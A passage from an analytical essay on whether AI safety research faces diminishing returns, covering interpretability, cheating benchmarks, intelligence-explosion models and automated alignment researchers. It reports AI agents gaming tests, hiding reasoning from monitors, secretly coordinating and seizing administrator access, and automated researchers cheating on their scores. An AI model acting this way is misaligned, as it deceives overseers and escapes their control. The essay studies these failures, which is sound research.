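An early paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), described how Anthropic had broken down a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny model into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. By May 2024 Anthropic had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that people used every day. When researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's replies turned to the bridge and even included claims to be the bridge.

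In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from a test of whether the autoencoder's features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team compared them with a linear probe, a much older method that needs much less computation. It adds up the model's internal activity using fixed weights and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. One that combined about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

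The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, though it kept them as a tool. In December 2025 it announced a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical problems where it could measure success.

Anthropic continued with a related method that traces how features influence one another. The company used it to show, for example, that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first represented Texas and then Austin. Its researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later in 2025, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to examine how Claude Sonnet 4.5 had changed during training and found stronger features for recognising artificial test situations. This is a better use for sparse autoencoders than detecting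 harmful prompts, because a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for.

This history doesn't look like depletion, since researchers kept finding more features as they scaled up the method. The features looked meaningful and reconstructed a model's activity well, but these qualities turned out to be poor predictors of practical usefulness. Wentworth could reasonably call this streetlighting, since both qualities were easy to measure. But researchers also recognized the mistake within 18 months and changed direction, as the optimists would expect. The success of the linear probe suggests that some easy and useful work was available all along, while most attention went to a more exciting method.

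### Whether new models bring new problems faster

Safety researchers also measure misbehaviour, and they clearly have more problems to study there than they once did. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In an early example, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces how the behaviour developed into deliberate cheating on programming tests and, in July 2026, into coordinated attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

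OpenAI's response to the agents' earlier behaviour shows the limits of fixing one fault at a time. For more than two months, its models had used an internal software system to pass messages to one another, and they eventually gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attacks followed soon after. This supports the optimists in one respect, because people could still investigate and respond after a serious failure, but they had not foreseen the problem and their first repair failed.

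Some models now have low measured rates of ordinary cheating. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on everyday tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines these figures with those in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

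| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that developers already have methods that greatly reduce this kind of cheating, and that some use them much better than others. Google's two models differ almost eightfold on the same test. A developer with a high rate may need to adopt existing methods more than it needs new research.

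Low rates of cheating still matter when agents do a lot of work. If an agent has 100 chances to cheat in a day, a rate of 4.1% means about four dishonest actions, and 0.8% means almost one. Gray Swan says developers should aim for very close to 0%.

Results on another test, CheatBench from the Center for AI Safety, are much less reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, and the next-best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Gray Swan's best model comes from OpenAI, so the two tests either cover different models or differ sharply on which developer has made the most progress. Neither test gives a rate that applies to cheating in general.

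Gray Swan works for AI laboratories but says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings (Gray Swan, 2026). It also keeps the test questions private, so that developers can't train models on them.

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, reviews several of them. One found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's; another found the same, except for Anthropic's; a third found that more capable models cheated less. The UK's AI Security Institute found no link between capability and cheating, and its researchers blamed training methods instead, according to CyberScoop. The evidence that cheating has become more sophisticated is stronger. Models also tend to look for another way to cheat when developers block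 the one they were using.

A fixed set of test scenarios can exaggerate progress. Suppose a model cheats on 40% of known opportunities, and developers reduce this to 4%. The next model still cheats on 4% of those, but it can also exploit opportunities its predecessor couldn't, and it cheats on 40% of the new ones. If half its opportunities are new, its overall rate is 22%. The old test would show a tenfold reduction in cheating, although the overall rate had fallen by less than half.

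Nobody has yet shown whether new problems are appearing faster than researchers can solve them. To find out, researchers would have to write new scenarios for each generation of models, keep running the old ones, and record how much effort it took to achieve each reduction in misbehaviour. So far, researchers have found plenty of misbehaviour in new models, so the search for it remains productive. But a new way in which models cheat can be easy to find and still hard to prevent, so discoveries could increase while safety declines.

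Some remedies also create harder problems. Researchers can often catch a model cheating by reading the notes it writes while it reasons. But if developers penalise the model for what these notes reveal, it can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating in ways that are harder to catch.

### What one more researcher adds

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at the University of Oxford, argued in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the value of more effort depends mainly on how much effort has already gone into it. He suggests that people who don't know even the order of magnitude of the difficulty should treat each doubling of total effort as roughly equally likely to solve the problem. Returns are then logarithmic, as in the field of 1,000 problems.

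Suppose a problem could take anywhere from ten to 100,000 researcher-years, with equal chances for each of the four orders of magnitude in between. The chance that a solution arrives as effort rises from x to y is

ln(y ÷ x) ÷ ln(10,000)

| Increase in total effort | Chance that it brings the solution | Average chance per added researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 researcher-years | 7.5% | 0.075% |
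| 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years | 7.5% | 0.0075% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years | 7.5% | 0.00075% |

Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years therefore produces as much progress as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each added researcher-year in the smaller field contributes ten times as much. This is the main argument for joining a neglected field early.

These chances apply before anyone starts work. After 100 unsuccessful researcher-years, the next 100 have a 10% chance of solving the problem. After 1,000, half of the original possibilities have been ruled out, and the next 1,000 have a 15% chance. Failure shows that the problem is harder than people might have hoped, but further work can still be worthwhile.

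The result also depends on whose work is counted, because most safety papers now come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. If outsiders have raised the total of useful work to five times what the specialists have done, an additional researcher is worth only a fifth of the value calculated from the specialists' work alone. But if outsiders mostly work on questions that don't matter for stronger systems, as Wentworth would expect, the important problems remain nearly as neglected as before.

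Logarithmic returns are a poor guide in several situations, such as when a project has a threshold. If an experiment needs 20 people, the first 19 achieve nothing until the twentieth joins, so joining a larger group can be worth more than joining a smaller one.

A shortage of mentors has the opposite effect. If 100 experienced researchers can each train five newcomers, the 501st newcomer may learn slowly and repeat old mistakes, but one more mentor would make room for five more people. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, led 48 of the safety papers in the conference count, more than any other organisation.

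Early researchers can also change the size of the field. Someone who starts a new line of work, writes the first textbook or persuades two capable people to join may contribute more through other people's work than through their own research. The formula leaves this out because it gives every researcher-year the same weight.

Counting researcher-years also leaves out deadlines. A field of 50 people that works for 20 years and a field of 1,000 that works for one year both provide 1,000 researcher-years, but the larger field has to work in parallel and will duplicate more work, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress (λ is below 1). The larger field also has only a year to learn from each generation of models. If safety methods have to be ready before AI passes human ability, a researcher who starts now is worth more than one who starts in ten years, even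 if the field is no larger by then.

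## Whether automated research can outpace depletion in AI safety

The number of people who join AI safety research will matter less if AI systems can do the research. Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Growth that fast could offset a great deal of depletion. But the same systems also speed up research on making AI more capable, so safety depends on whether safety research or capabilities research gains more from them.

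### When research pays for more research

AI research is a special case because its results, unlike a better variety of wheat, can do more research. A more efficient AI model lets a laboratory run more copies on the same chips, and those copies can look for the next improvement.

The *returns parameter*, r, is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For AI, efficiency means how much research a model does with a given amount of computing. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research on a fixed stock of chips, and cumulative effort has just doubled in 12 months. The next doubling requires twice as much effort. If r is 1, the AI is now twice as efficient, so the next doubling also takes 12 months. If r is 2, the AI is four times as efficient and needs six months. If r is 0.5, it is 1.4 times as efficient and needs 17 months. In general,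 each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | Slows down |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Stays exponential |
| 1.07 | 12 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | Speeds up gradually |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | Speeds up abruptly |

When r is above 1, each doubling of effort yields more than enough progress to double effort again, so progress accelerates even if nobody buys more chips or hires more people. Researchers call this a *software intelligence explosion*. By the formula, infinitely many doublings would take two years if r is 2 and 21 years if r is 1.07, though a real system would reach some physical limit first.

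In the idea production function, r equals λ ÷ β when A stands for efficiency. If λ is 1, r is about one third for the US economy, where β is just over 3, and 5 for computer chips, where β is 0.2. Chip progress still did not explode, because transistors couldn't do the research and the industry had to keep hiring people.

### How large r is for AI

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that AI efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year while the staff of leading laboratories has doubled about 1.24 times. This gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Other published estimates are spread just as widely.

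| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, mainly running costs (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run. One estimate uses the prices of openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. With the effect of better hardware removed, the estimated computing needed to reach that score fell 3.2-fold a year. That figure alone would give an r of about 1.4.

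Another estimate, from researchers who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, would give an r of only 0.1. Of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023, only a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help at any scale, and the other factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger. This matters for the feedback argument, which assumes a fixed stock of chips, because some of these gains might stop if models stopped growing.

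Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods don't match either. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Staff are also only one research input, so if laboratories expanded their computing for experiments faster than their staff, dividing by staff growth alone overstates r.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more able ones

Most models of this feedback treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading expert. His own model separates efficiency from *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In that model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

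If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit the speed of research. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in a research project and every task is essential. People can concentrate on the remaining 10%, but even with unlimited AI labour the project goes at most ten times as fast. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Progress then slows, as it does in a country whose population has stopped growing.

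Tadepalli measures capability with METR's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combining this with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people did half of all research, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and the next to 8%.

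On this measure, capability is improving about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, even though he counts only the growth in time horizons that comes from better software, which is less than half of the total. Efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. When he ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of runs, capability in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

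The model also assumes that some tasks always need people, and it does not separately represent AI with better judgement than any person about what to study. Both choices could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

### The limits of computing and time

The main rebuttal is that this model leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Suppose 1,000 people share a cluster that runs 1,000 experiments a week. If the laboratory replaces them with 10,000 AI researchers, each can run only one experiment every ten weeks, unless each experiment also needs less computing. AI researchers could plan each experiment more carefully, but extra planning eventually stops helping. Published estimates of how well research labour can replace computing range from not at all to easily, so nobody can yet say how much this limit matters.

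Some research also takes time no matter how many researchers and chips are available. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before they can build on it. AI experiments have the same problem, since many steps in training a model depend on earlier ones. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner.

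In the standard formula with a constant λ, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell proposes a ceiling on how much effort a field can use at once. The ceiling rises as people develop better tools for dividing and combining work. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer or not happen. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs, but not sufficient.

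### Why safety research may gain less

Safety research has a weaker feedback loop of its own. A better way to detect deception may let people trust AI researchers with more of the work, but it doesn't let a laboratory run more of them. Safety therefore benefits from automation only if developers assign AI researchers to it and can tell whether the results are right.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed in a 2025 essay how this could go wrong. His goal is AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks building such a system is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and that it would then help with the harder problem. Developers could still fail in several ways:

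- The AI may be *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. It could sabotage its research or pretend to be less capable than it is.
- An honest AI may still produce poor research because people reward it for work that only looks good.
- The field may have too few examples of excellent alignment research to train on, or developers may not do the tedious work of adapting AI to it.
- Developers may have a trustworthy AI researcher but give it too little time, money or computing before they build something more dangerous.

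Carlsmith spends most of the essay on the problem of judging research, which he thinks varies by type.

| Type of research | How people judge it | Example from safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on a test |
| Normal science | Experiments and predictions, with some judgement | Finding out how a model represents a concept |
| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe |

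Capabilities research has many metrics to improve, so automated researchers can learn quickly what works. Much safety research resembles normal science, which people have judged fairly well. Conceptual work is the hardest to automate safely, because experts can disagree about it for decades. A computer can check an AI's mathematical proof, but there is no similar check for a claim about how a future model will behave.

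Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He suggests automating experimental safety research first, then using it to test ways of judging conceptual work, such as having AIs debate each other or examining what happens inside them. He also expects companies to work hard on judging AI output, because they need to solve the same problem in biology, business and capabilities research.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think AI safety is a worse case for automated research than those fields. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if it isn't scheming. In most fields, further experiments would eventually reveal such a mistake, but in AI safety a company might already have released a dangerous model by then.

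Some researchers expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than people's. If developers train AI to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. An AI doing research can also make mistakes that people rarely would. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

Automated researchers are also likely to make similar errors, since copies of a model share the same training. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in only one of 1,000 cases. But if they share a blind spot that hides the flaw 5% of the time, all three miss it in at least 5% of cases, which is at least 50 times as often. More studies of the same kind would barely reduce that risk, so automation could produce a huge number of safety papers without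 improving safety much.

### Experiments with automated safety researchers

The published experiments mostly test research with a score, where automation should be easiest. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers measure how much of the gap between the two models a method recovers:

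(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Each term is a score on the same test. A result of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

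The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The two people only tuned known methods, and if they worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the final test partly measured how well they had adapted to it. They used the unlimited submissions to cheat in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they found correct answers by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose.

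The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, no more than random variation. They suspect that they applied it badly. Still, in their one test on a much larger model, success on small models did little to predict the result.

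A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They could train a model for about 30 minutes per attempt, but not on test questions or a stronger model's answers. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, and they hid one test for each fault from the agents.

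All ten leading methods beat the original, untrained model on the hidden tests. Improvement on the tests the agents could see varied greatly. The table shows how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed, as reported in the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

| Fault | Share of the gap closed |
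|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Answering disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Making unsupported claims | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 at $4 an hour each, excluding the computing for training. One person cost up to $1,200 for eight hours at $150 an hour.

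People could not test and revise their ideas, though, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that attempt was. If all the attempts were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. The hidden tests show that the methods had a real effect, but they don't show that the agents were better researchers than people with the same chance to experiment.

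In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the measured safety gap using only about 2,400 examples. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%. This is the most relevant result for plans in which each generation of AI helps align the next, though it covers only the same ten faults.

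About 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage. They also expect progress to slow when faults appear only after an AI has worked for days, since each attempt would take days instead of half an hour. Safety could then fall behind capabilities even if AI researchers were equally good at both.

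These experiments show that AI can greatly increase research productivity on faults that already have good tests, but they provide much less evidence about dangers that nobody has learned to measure. The paper's title changed accordingly, from "reliably" mitigating alignment failures to mitigating "well-characterized" ones.

### Work that must happen in sequence

Even a vast number of AI researchers may not help with work in which each step depends on the last. One alignment researcher illustrates this with a hypothetical project of 1,000 person-years. People can divide 900 of them into separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that cannot be split, each taking one person 25 years. There is just enough time to finish the project if superhuman AI arrives in 26 years, but not if it arrives in 24, even if everything else is done.

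Studying how current models behave is relatively easy to divide among researchers, who can run different tests at the same time. Developing the right concepts for thinking about minds may be much harder to split up, because a field might need to build a theory, discover what is wrong with it and train new researchers before anyone sees a better approach.

In the idea production function, λ is close to 1 for work that researchers can divide freely and close to 0 for work that they can't. With 100 times as many researchers, a field with a λ of 0.7 progresses about 25 times as fast, and one with a λ of 0.4 only about six times as fast. Nobody has measured λ for capabilities or safety research, but if capabilities research is easier to divide, expanding both equally would leave safety further behind.

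The weak-to-strong experiment showed that AI agents doing research can duplicate one another's work. When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches. Giving each a different starting direction kept their ideas more varied and produced better results faster. But in the later study, agents with more varied ideas did not make more progress. In that study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique.

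AI could also think faster than people, which would shorten work that must be done in sequence. If an AI reasoned ten times as fast as a person, a 25-year chain of thought would take two and a half years. This wouldn't shorten experiments that have to run for a fixed time, and people would still need time to check the conclusions. Automation therefore helps theoretical work mainly by speeding it up, whereas experimental work benefits mainly from having more AI researchers working at once.

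### Gan's models of safety and computing

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how a laboratory could divide its computing between safety research, capabilities research and customers. The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. The model's *hazard* is the chance per month of a permanent loss of human control, if that hasn't already happened.

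Safety knowledge in the model is the amount by which research lowers the logarithm of the hazard. Each equal addition to knowledge therefore cuts the hazard by the same percentage, and an addition of about 0.69 halves it. The speed of learning is

½ + ½ × √(safety's share of computing ÷ 5%)

At full speed, the laboratory gives 5% of its computing to safety research, so the learning speed is 1. The table shows how long the hazard then takes to halve, based on Gan's figure of 2.9 months when all computing goes to safety.

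| Safety's share of computing | Speed of learning | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 2.08 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

Returns diminish steeply, because a tenfold increase in the share of computing makes learning only 2.08 times as fast. Half of the baseline learning speed needs no dedicated computing.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks who should give up computing for safety research. The standard division of computing is 50% for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Moving computing from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers that chance to 51% without delaying capabilities. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during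 the 18-month period.

These percentages follow from assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. In both cases the policy roughly halves the total hazard over the period, and the final risk depends heavily on the starting risk.

Taking computing from capabilities research instead of from customers also gives safety researchers more time, but it delays the benefits of better AI. Gan finds that taking it from customers sacrifices less if they can use most of the computing that capabilities research no longer needs at the end of the period. If they can't use that computing, or if capabilities research uses a very large share to begin with, slowing capabilities research sacrifices less.

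The scenario also assumes, in effect, that automation and depletion cancel out in safety research. Over the 18 months, total computing grows eightfold and AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast for the same computing. Yet at a constant share of computing, safety research cuts the hazard by the same percentage every month. The scenario is too pessimistic if AIs improve at safety research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and too optimistic if people can't check the AIs' work.

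### What a slowdown would buy

Dario Amodei has argued that slowing the growth of capabilities could give researchers an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing, as Gan summarises his proposal. The AI Futures Project lists four options:

- A temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing for customers and published safety research, such as 70% and 25%.
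- A rule that laboratories can use only older models for AI research, for example those from nine months earlier.
- A limit on the risk each company may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors to enforce it.

Extra time helps only to the extent that safety research is productive during it. A pause avoids the risk of training a stronger model, but existing models can still cause a catastrophe, so an unproductive pause only prolongs that danger. The table applies Gan's learning formula to three ways of using a 12-month pause. For each, it shows the hazard from a model of fixed capability after the pause as a share of the hazard before it.

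| Use of computing during the pause | Hazard left at the scenario's productivity | Hazard left if safety research is half as productive |
|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 60% | 77% |
| 5% for safety research | 36% | 60% |
| 55% for safety research | 11% | 33% |

The last row assumes that safety research receives all the computing that capabilities research gives up. If that computing goes to customers instead, much of the pause is wasted, even in a scenario that treats safety research as fairly productive. If safety research achieves nothing, all three rows stay at 100%.

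A government might want to promise to limit both monthly risk and delay, since a rival could overtake a laboratory that waits too long. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would have about 57 times the permitted hazard without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. This would take 17.2 months if all computing went to safety research, and the limit on delay allows 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

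One strategy that comes close to this minimum is to work only on safety at first and develop capabilities later. Computing keeps growing in the meantime, so a laboratory that waits a year can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use more for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for a laboratory using this strategy to keep both promises, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

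Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard in Gan's model. Amodei argues that current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The experiments at Anthropic support his claim for faults that can be tested reliably, but Gan's hazard comes from more capable systems, whose faults may be harder to measure.

The rule about older models could help safety keep up if it applied only to capabilities research. Safety researchers would have the best AI available, while capabilities researchers worked with models from nine months earlier. But regulators would have to tell the two kinds of research apart, and good safety research can also make AI more capable.
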